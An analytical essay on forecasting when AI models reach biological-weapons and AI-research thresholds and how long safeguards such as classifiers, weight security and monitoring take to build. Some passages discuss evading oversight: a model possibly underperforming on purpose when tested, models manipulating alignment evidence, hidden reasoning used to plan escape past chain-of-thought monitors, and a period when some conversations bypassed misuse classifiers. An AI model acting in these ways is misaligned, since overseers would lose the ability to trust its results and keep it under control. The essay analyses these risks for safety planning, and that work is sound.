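Forecasters of biological weapons risks have almost no incidents like the Hugging Face breach to learn from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the modern rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so nobody can check a forecast against real cases. The available evidence is mostly question sets, expert surveys and a few trials, only one of which was both large and run in a laboratory.

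### From a knowledge test to an outbreak

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. A simpler version has four: the attacker must know what to do, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. The chance of an attack succeeding is the product of the chances at each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded:

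P = knowledge × acquisition × laboratory × release

Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker's chances of completing the four steps are 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. His overall chance of success is then 0.2%. A model that answers all his questions correctly raises the first chance to 100% and the overall chance to 0.4%. After that, a model with even better answers makes no difference unless it also helps with another step. If it doubles his chance of success in the laboratory, his overall chance doubles to 0.8%. A higher score on a knowledge test can therefore mean a large increase in danger or almost none.

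The later steps may protect less than this suggests, because an attacker can sometimes try more than one route. If he has two independent ways to obtain materials, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Machines are also taking over some laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In follow-up experiments, code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high worked on a real robot.

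### The Virology Capabilities Test and a forecast that was five years late

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers the knowledge step. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anterola and colleagues report a best model score of about 52%, against about 22% for experts. They also report that the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 30%, already above the experts.

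In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. According to the institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the higher figure is for 2028 and assumes that a model reaches that level in early 2026.

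Most participants expected that models would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025. A developer who trusted the forecast and needed two years to build a safeguard would have started around 2028, three years after a model reached that level.

It is less clear that the risk rose fivefold in April 2025. After o3 had met the condition, the institute surveyed a different group of 77 forecasters and experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that this group's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. Perhaps the new group didn't know about the VCT result, or thought it mattered less. Individual estimates also varied widely, with a quarter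 of the group giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more.

### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of the laboratory step, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were switched off.

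The main outcome was success in three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better in four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. They also generally got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success in a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

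So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need around 430 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

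Novices do much better with AI on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn hands-on skills better by watching than by reading. Novices may also not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Still, in the cell-culture task, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

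The trial used older models, which limits how well its results apply to late 2026. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. By the time they published the results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

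The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or help from a specialist. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict the results before they came out. The respondents made the opposite mistake from the one they had made about the VCT.

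| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will a model match the best virology team on the VCT? | After 2030, for most participants | By April 2025 |
| How many novices will succeed with the internet alone? | 12% | 6.6% |
| How many will succeed with models as well? | 27% | 5.2% |

The virologists in the group were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them. Developers rely on such specialists to judge what a test score means in practice. If specialists overestimate what a novice can do in a laboratory, a developer who follows their advice may expect the danger too early. In most other fields this would be a minor problem, because forecasters would soon see what happened and correct their estimates.

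### Raising safeguards because nobody could rule the danger out

Anthropic had to decide on protections before the trial began. Its policy required a stronger set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It also required ASL-3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

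The evidence for Claude Opus 4 was mixed. In one trial, people using the model to draft plans for acquiring a weapon scored 2.5 times as high as those without it, according to a table of past studies in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). Someone with a better plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so in May 2025 it released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, which include security against sophisticated non-state attackers.

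Anthropic could do this on time because it had begun preparing the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

OpenAI took the same precaution from July 2025. When it released GPT-5 in August, it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High level for biology, but treated it as High anyway, as Anterola and colleagues recount. Companies with similar thresholds can still disagree about when models reach them. Google DeepMind has a threshold that means much the same as OpenAI's, but in November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than GPT-5, had not reached it.

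A developer who follows the precautionary rule needs safeguards by the date when its tests stop being reassuring, which may be long before a model becomes dangerous. The earlier date is easier to forecast because test scores show when models are approaching the level of experts, whereas nobody has data on when novices will start to succeed at building weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from tricking models into giving forbidden help and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

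Acting early has drawbacks, and the developer may never learn whether it was necessary. A model can cross a test-score threshold years before anyone finds out whether that score corresponds to real danger. For the VCT, more than a year and a half has passed since April 2025, and the only large laboratory trial since then was too small to settle the question.

### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean in late 2026

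Anthropic's lower threshold, now called CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 since Opus 4. But according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic found the threshold's wording too vague to be confident whether a model reaches it, in the April 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.7.

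CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Until the spring of 2026, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the Opus 4.7 report, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" met this definition if it was read literally, but argued that a literal reading didn't capture the risk it had in mind. Anthropic then changed the definition, which it calls a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

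In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross the revised CB-2 threshold. It called this judgment much less clear than those for earlier models. Read literally, the old wording might well have covered Mythos 5. The new wording may describe the real danger better, but a forecast made for the old CB-2 can't be compared with what happened under the new one.

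In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2. It also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, could not replace the specialists a team would need to make a novel weapon. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. If the tests that matter most take experts weeks to run, a developer can't repeat them often enough to plot a trend.

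### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a cheaper way to keep up with new models. They measure uplift as a ratio, U, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that the model makes no difference. They would run careful trials on some models and then use regression, a method for fitting a formula to past data, to predict U from ordinary benchmark scores:

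U ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

Each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on a benchmark. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift within days and run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

A small made-up example of the method shows how much data it needs. Anterola and colleagues list approximate VCT scores for several models, along with results from trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped experts write laboratory protocols. The line below, which includes a constant, passes through the results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 and predicts the results for the other models.

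| Model | VCT score | Uplift on the line | What the company found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35% | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 2.17 | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 2.67 | "Modest" uplift, no ratio given |

The line wrongly predicts an increase for the third model, Opus 4.6. It puts the model above 2, the level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign, but Anthropic's testers thought it less useful than its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the rise and the fall in the trial results may both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

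A serious regression would need many more trials, all measuring the same thing. Opus 4, for example, scored 2.5 when people planned how to acquire a weapon but 1.82 when they wrote protocols. Vaccaro and colleagues found nine public evaluations of harmful uplift, one of them about cyber attacks. Only five reported a ratio, and only one released its data. The team acknowledges that the studies are too sparse and inconsistent to guide policy with confidence.

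Even with more data, a formula fitted to old models may not hold for new ones. Models already score near the maximum on some question sets about planning biological threats. Testers also have to use safe proxy tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on one task predict results on similar ones before anyone relies on these proxies. They suggest accepting a proxy if it explains more than a quarter of the variation, which is a low threshold for a forecast used to decide when safeguards must be ready.

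### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues start from the other end and ask how much harm society would accept. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm done by a successful one. A threshold would be the level of ability at which AI adds more expected harm than society is willing to accept. The calculation also accounts for how a company releases its model, since more attackers can use open weights than a service that checks its customers.

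For cyber attacks, they could make rough estimates from crime surveys and AISI's simulated networks, and they proposed using any complete run of The Last Ones as a trigger. They could not do the same for biology. Suppose there is one serious attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of success and a million deaths if it works. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. If the first two numbers could each be ten times too high or too low, the expected harm could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 deaths a year.

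The three companies' lower thresholds already mean much the same thing, so Anterola and colleagues think what's missing is a good way to measure them. They want a test that current models haven't saturated, that several companies accept, and that covers every step from planning to release. No existing test meets all three conditions. Their provisional rule would trigger when experts estimate that AI has raised the chance of success by a set factor, such as two, mainly by helping with acquisition, production and release. The rule also requires expert-level scores on the VCT, which models have already achieved, but the estimates for the later steps don't exist yet.

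How much harm should count is also open to dispute. California's Senate Bill 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, while the companies wrote their biological thresholds for far larger catastrophes. A safeguard timed to prevent a pandemic could therefore come too late to prevent the smaller attacks the law also covers.

Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would supply one of the missing numbers. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They also considered a much more worrying result, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, with 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak then rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete the other steps.

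## How long safeguards take to build and how long they last

To schedule a safeguard, a developer needs a forecast of when a model will reach a threshold and an estimate of how long the safeguard will take to build. Developers publish much less about this lead time. METR's chart covers years of models, but the evidence on lead times is mostly the dates when a company announced a piece of work, postponed it or declared it finished.

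### Protecting the weights from theft

RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it can probably keep away from the model's weights.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
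| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The same agencies appear in the last two rows, but at SL4 the weights are one of many targets, and at SL5 a government wants them badly enough to commit its best people and methods.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that any developer reach roughly SL4 when its models can replace world-leading specialists in making novel biological weapons or can dramatically accelerate AI research. The policy sets no date for Anthropic to reach SL4.

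Published estimates of the time needed to secure model weights are rough. An automatically generated summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. RAND judged that companies could not yet protect weights robustly against states and would need help from national security agencies to do so. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached even SL3.

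Five years is much further ahead than anyone can usefully forecast AI capabilities. If time horizons double every 4 months, they double 15 times in five years and end up about 33,000 times longer. A developer who wanted SL5 in place by November 2026 would have had to start in November 2021, before any test results justified it.

Partial measures can come much sooner. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. In November it had highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Restricting these clusters is much less than isolating the whole company, so Anthropic's doubts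 in May may have been justified.

The lead time also depends on how many people a company assigns to the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its clusters by default. AI can help too. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers that number representative of what AI is finding across the industry. Claude is also helping the company write replacements for software it used to get from outsiders. These fixes are progress, but the number fixed doesn't show which of RAND's attackers could still get in.

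### Blocking misuse

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the best-documented case of a misuse safeguard going from plan to use. They include classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous requests, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic named ASL-3 in its first safety policy in September 2023 and first applied the protections to a model in May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

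That is 20 months, but it doesn't measure how long the protections take to build. Nobody needed them for most of that period, and the dates don't show when engineers began or how hard they worked. A company in a hurry could probably have finished sooner.

Even after launch, the safeguard did not cover every conversation. From May 2025 to April 2026, some conversations bypassed the biological classifiers, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, an Argentine report on Anthropic's August risk report. These conversations came through outside suppliers that collected human ratings of Anthropic's models, and they involved about 50,000 people and roughly 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic rechecked them, it found 1,197 conversations of possible concern but no clearly worrying use that had significantly helped someone with a weapon. It still raised its estimate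 of the risk, because a protection it had believed active had been off for months. Counted from September 2023, full coverage took about 31 months instead of 20.

A developer also can't start building a safeguard, or estimate how long it will take, before deciding what it should do. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next safety level, ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it. Obsolete points out that when ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic's policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original arrangement.

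### Anthropic's roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It also keeps the old versions, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what happened. The table, taken from Anthropic's *Previous goals*, lists the goals the company had closed by 19 October. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, and Claude's Constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

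| Goal | Original target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on retaining customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and begin "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| Inventory of what extreme security would need | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Met |
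| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | Met by 8 July |
| Checks that models follow Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, and high for some parts | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated red-teaming as good as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic was highly confident about writing a report and choosing some projects, but both tasks are easy to schedule. It had mostly moderate confidence in the two harder goals, and it met one almost three months early and retired the other. Seven goals are too few to judge how reliable its confidence is, and Anthropic itself assesses whether it met them.

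The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic compared its automated system with human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

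The company had warned that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict. It allowed about ten and a half months for the work, which took seven and a half. Now that the system exists, future safeguards may take less time, because engineers can find out within two days whether a new classifier has obvious weaknesses.

The security inventory was a much smaller task, but it took far longer than planned. Anthropic set the goal on 2 April and allowed six weeks. In May it moved the deadline to the end of September, which quadrupled the planned time. It did so because it preferred to put people on strengthening its existing systems, not because the inventory was difficult to write. Even then it had done little on physical security. A company with several safeguards to build can finish one sooner by delaying another, so a developer who estimates each project separately will underestimate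 the time needed for all of them.

Anthropic still had five goals open on 19 October:

| Goal | Target |
|---|---|
| Policy proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | 1 January 2027 |
| Investigations of attempted misuse with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
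| Policy proposals on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |
| A strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

### Were the safeguards ready for the research threshold?

In the roadmap, Anthropic wrote that its models might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have finished most of its goals by then. But on 10 November 2026 it determined that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Its policy lists five things the company plans to have at that threshold, and they were at very different stages.

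| Planned safeguard | State on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot security projects | Prototypes built, little done on physical security |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | Due seven weeks later |
| Systematic alignment assessments | In use, with less adversarial testing than intended |
| Red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | Finished five weeks earlier |
| Risk reports with outside review | August report published, METR's review of its research section out on 5 November |

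Monitoring was the main gap. Anthropic told investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work. Monitoring is the planned safeguard that most directly addresses that danger.

How late the monitoring was depends on the date used for the threshold. The determination is based on what Anthropic expects from future models, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company didn't name those models or give a date. If they arrive in the spring of 2027, monitoring that starts in January will be early. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026. If so, the monitoring would be five and a half months late even if it met its January target.

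In the same policy, Anthropic also gives a more demanding list of what it recommends every leading developer should be able to show at this threshold. Security should be around SL4, and malicious insiders, even if they include the chief executive, should get no significant help towards a catastrophe from the company's own models. Anthropic's roadmap has no target date for meeting that list in full.

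### What the February 2026 rewrite removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did, so development had to wait if a safeguard was late. The third version, which took effect on 24 February, removed that unconditional commitment. It separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

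The new policy also stopped assigning a fixed set of protections to each future danger level. It now says a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe enough, and it leaves the details open. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which measures will make it safe. The roadmap's goals are nonbinding public targets, and Anthropic promises to grade itself on them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it.

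Anthropic defends the change as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had also always been able to revise the old policy.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. A developer that promises to make a good argument, and then judges for itself whether the argument is good, can hardly fail. Anthropic's defence explains why it doesn't want to pause alone, but it doesn't answer this objection. Outside reviewers help somewhat. The policy requires a full external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers models beyond the research threshold, although the reviewers can only comment.

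Some conditional commitments remain. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model beyond the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second condition will rarely be met, since Amodei writes that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

The rewrite changes what happens when a safeguard is late. Under the old rule, the delay meant lost months for Anthropic. The company may now go ahead, in which case the public bears more of the risk. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause in other cases, and in November 2026 the company chose to do so without a secure lead.

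### Alignment work and the case for starting a training run

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had. This is according to the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), in which Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

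Anthropic is delaying the training of its latest AI model by "at least" six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others. Amodei will still extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

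Researchers can't dependably estimate how long alignment work will take because they have no reliable test for when it is done, whereas a security team can count the items left on its list. Anthropic's alignment team checked a sample of its training data for material that conflicted with the Constitution and found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later rerun again flagged nothing. Either the data is clean or the check is too weak to find the problem, and the results can't distinguish between the two. Anthropic stopped running the check routinely. In October, it retired the whole alignment goal while it considers which goals would be more effective, leaving its roadmap with no dated goal for alignment.

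Part of Anthropic's retired goal was to attack its own arguments for believing its models are aligned. To do this, researchers train a model to have bad intentions and see whether the assessment exposes it. Anthropic did less of this work than it had intended, and published the results. It had also warned in February that examining a new model's inner workings might take longer than the time available before release.

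When nobody can predict how long a safeguard will take to build, a developer can delay the training run until the safeguard is ready. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation along these lines, which would require a company to assess the risks from its alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models, and regulators could block training as well as release.

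Anthropic's industry recommendations give an idea of what such a case would contain at the research threshold. The developer would have to argue that:

- no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it;
- employees with the highest access don't either, which probably means restricting and monitoring them too;
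- the models have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

The last argument is the hardest to make because AI systems may be doing much of the research behind it by then. Anthropic therefore wants developers to consider whether their models have manipulated the evidence.

A case made before training has a further weakness because the developer can't yet test the model and must argue from earlier models and a forecast of what the next one will be able to do. If the new model is much more capable than forecast, as Claude Mythos Preview was on AISI's cyber tasks, the argument was about a weaker model than the one the developer now has. A second assessment after training would catch some of these errors, but too late to prevent any harm the model could do during training.

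Pausing also doesn't produce safeguards unless people build them in the meantime. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that companies needed to use the extra time to put in place serious preventive controls, which he thought still seemed missing.

### How safeguards wear out

A safeguard that works at first may stop working while the developer still relies on it. Anthropic acknowledges this about its ASL-3 protections. It promises to keep them at least as rigorous as they are now, but doesn't promise that they will be as effective against future attackers.

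Security levels are especially vulnerable to AI progress because RAND defines them by the attackers they must stop. If a company reaches SL3 and AI then lets a criminal group carry out operations that used to need a state agency, the company's unchanged defences will no longer keep that group out. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's simulated company network for a median of $168 per run, so expert help with at least some attacks has become very cheap. A developer aiming for SL4 in two years therefore has to plan for what attackers will be able to do by then.

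Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective for another reason. A monitor can find signs of a harmful plan in that text only as long as the model needs to write its plan down. Researchers had predicted that the time horizon without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but in September 2026 they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's was already 15 to 40 minutes.

That estimate needs care, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks for it to fail. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives several ways of handling the problem. These are the results for the tasks that require a short answer:

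| Treatment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the existing tasks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |
| Remove the benchmarks that Astra has saturated | 9 minutes |

One commenter asked what evidence justified the imaginary failures, since they lower the estimate so much. The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative without them, and that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku. It would be surprising if a model that fails those could solve a day-long problem without writing anything down. The exact estimate depends on how many imaginary failures the researchers add, but all three treatments put Astra's estimate above 7 minutes, more than a year before 2028.

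A lower estimate for Astra is possible, because its typical horizon is 2 to 3 minutes on the benchmarks that can still measure it individually, about the same as the overall estimate for GPT-5.5. But these benchmarks leave out some of the tasks at which Astra improved most. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 28% without written reasoning and Astra solved 92%.

Commenters disagree about what a model could do with this ability. One thinks a few minutes of unseen thought are enough for a model to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking first steps, and that it could do this any number of times during a long task. Another thinks even an hour is too little to plan a large operation or evade good monitors, provided the companies are competent. Astra's 80% horizon is only about a minute and a half with the imaginary tasks included, so a long hidden plan would probably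 contain mistakes, which supports the second view for now.

The text that models do write may also contain less for monitors to find. When the researchers had Astra read a count from 1 to 500 before answering, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no reasoning, but they apparently let the model do more reasoning internally.

Developers can still watch what a model does and avoid making its reasoning harder to read. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, Anthropic now assesses whether it would make models harder to monitor. That may make this safeguard last longer, but it means giving up some methods that would make models more capable.

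### When others release the same capability

A developer can contain a capability only until someone else offers it without protection. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so this lead gives a rough idea of how soon anyone might be able to download a comparable model. Anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without a company monitoring its use.

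Let G be the number of months between a developer's model reaching a dangerous ability and an open-weight model matching it, and let d be the number of months by which the developer's safeguard is late. The safeguard then contains the ability for

G − d months

If the lag is 6 to 12 months, a safeguard that is ready on time works for that long, and one that is five months late works for one to seven months. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections 20 months after naming them. At that pace, a developer could easily spend longer preparing a misuse safeguard than the safeguard spends containing the ability it was built for.

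The lag could be shorter or longer than it appears. Amodei describes a general lead, but an open model could catch up sooner in biology or hacking than overall. He also argues for restricting chip exports to China, and the value of that policy depends partly on how large the lead is and whether it can grow. The effective lag may be longer because some Chinese models stay closed and powerful open weights need expensive hardware to run at scale. A developer that keeps its best models internal for months may also be further ahead of open models than comparisons of released models suggest. Containment can end even earlier if a closed competitor has weak safeguards, since the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

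Those months can still be very useful if others use them to prepare. Software companies can fix flaws that the restricted model finds, and sellers of synthetic DNA can begin screening their orders. These defences keep working after the open model appears. The developer also has to keep protecting its newer models, and it still needs alignment and internal monitoring because an open model elsewhere doesn't make the developer's own agents safer.

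## Deciding when to start under an uncertain date

The formula for scheduling a safeguard, T − L, takes one threshold date (T) and one lead time (L), but a developer has a range of possible values for each. If the developer plans for the median threshold date, the safeguard will be late half the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to be late than early.

### A rule for the ready date

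Suppose that each month a safeguard stands ready before the danger arrives costs the developer one unit, in staff time, computing power and lost sales. Each month the safeguard is late costs k units. Let F(r) be the chance that the danger has already arrived by month r. If the developer postpones the ready date from r by one month, it saves one unit if the danger hasn't arrived and loses k units if it has. Postponing therefore pays as long as

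1 − F(r) > k · F(r)

and the best ready date is the one at which the two sides are equal:

F(r) = 1 / (1 + k)

Shops solve the same problem when they decide how many newspapers to order without knowing how many they will sell.

If a late month costs 19 times as much as an early one, the developer should be ready when the chance that the danger has already arrived is 1 in 20, or 5%. Turning that into months requires a forecast. Take an invented one with a median of 14 months, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 (a log-normal distribution). The chance is then about two thirds that the danger arrives between 8 and 26 months from now. The 5% point is

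14 × e^(−1.645 × 0.6) ≈ 5.2 months

If the safeguard takes 12 months to build, work should have started almost 7 months ago. If it starts today, the danger has a 40% chance of arriving first, and in those cases the safeguard will be about 4 months late on average.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured k. The next table shows how the ready date depends on it.

| Cost of a late month relative to an early one (k) | Chance of arrival by the ready date | Ready date |
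|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14 months |
| 4 | 20% | 8.4 months |
| 9 | 10% | 6.5 months |
| 19 | 5% | 5.2 months |
| 99 | 1% | 3.5 months |

A wider spread can outweigh a later median. With k at 19, a median of 24 months and a spread of 0.6 give a ready date of 8.9 months. Raising the spread to 1.0 moves the ready date to 4.6 months, which is earlier than in the original example even though the median is ten months later. A forecaster who moves the median later but becomes less sure of it may therefore have to tell the developer to be ready sooner.

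Forecasters mostly publish and discuss medians, and the early tails of their forecasts are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives, for each danger, a date by which it has a 5% chance of arriving. If those dates are right, only about one danger in twenty will arrive before its date, so checking them would take dozens of resolved forecasts. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the speed-up in the trends that occurred in 2026.

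A developer who starts the 12-month safeguard today and accepts only a 5% chance of being late would need a very precise forecast. With a median of 14 months, the 90% interval would have to run from 12 to about 16 months. The margin of error in Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon alone spread the forecast date for month-long tasks over 11 months.

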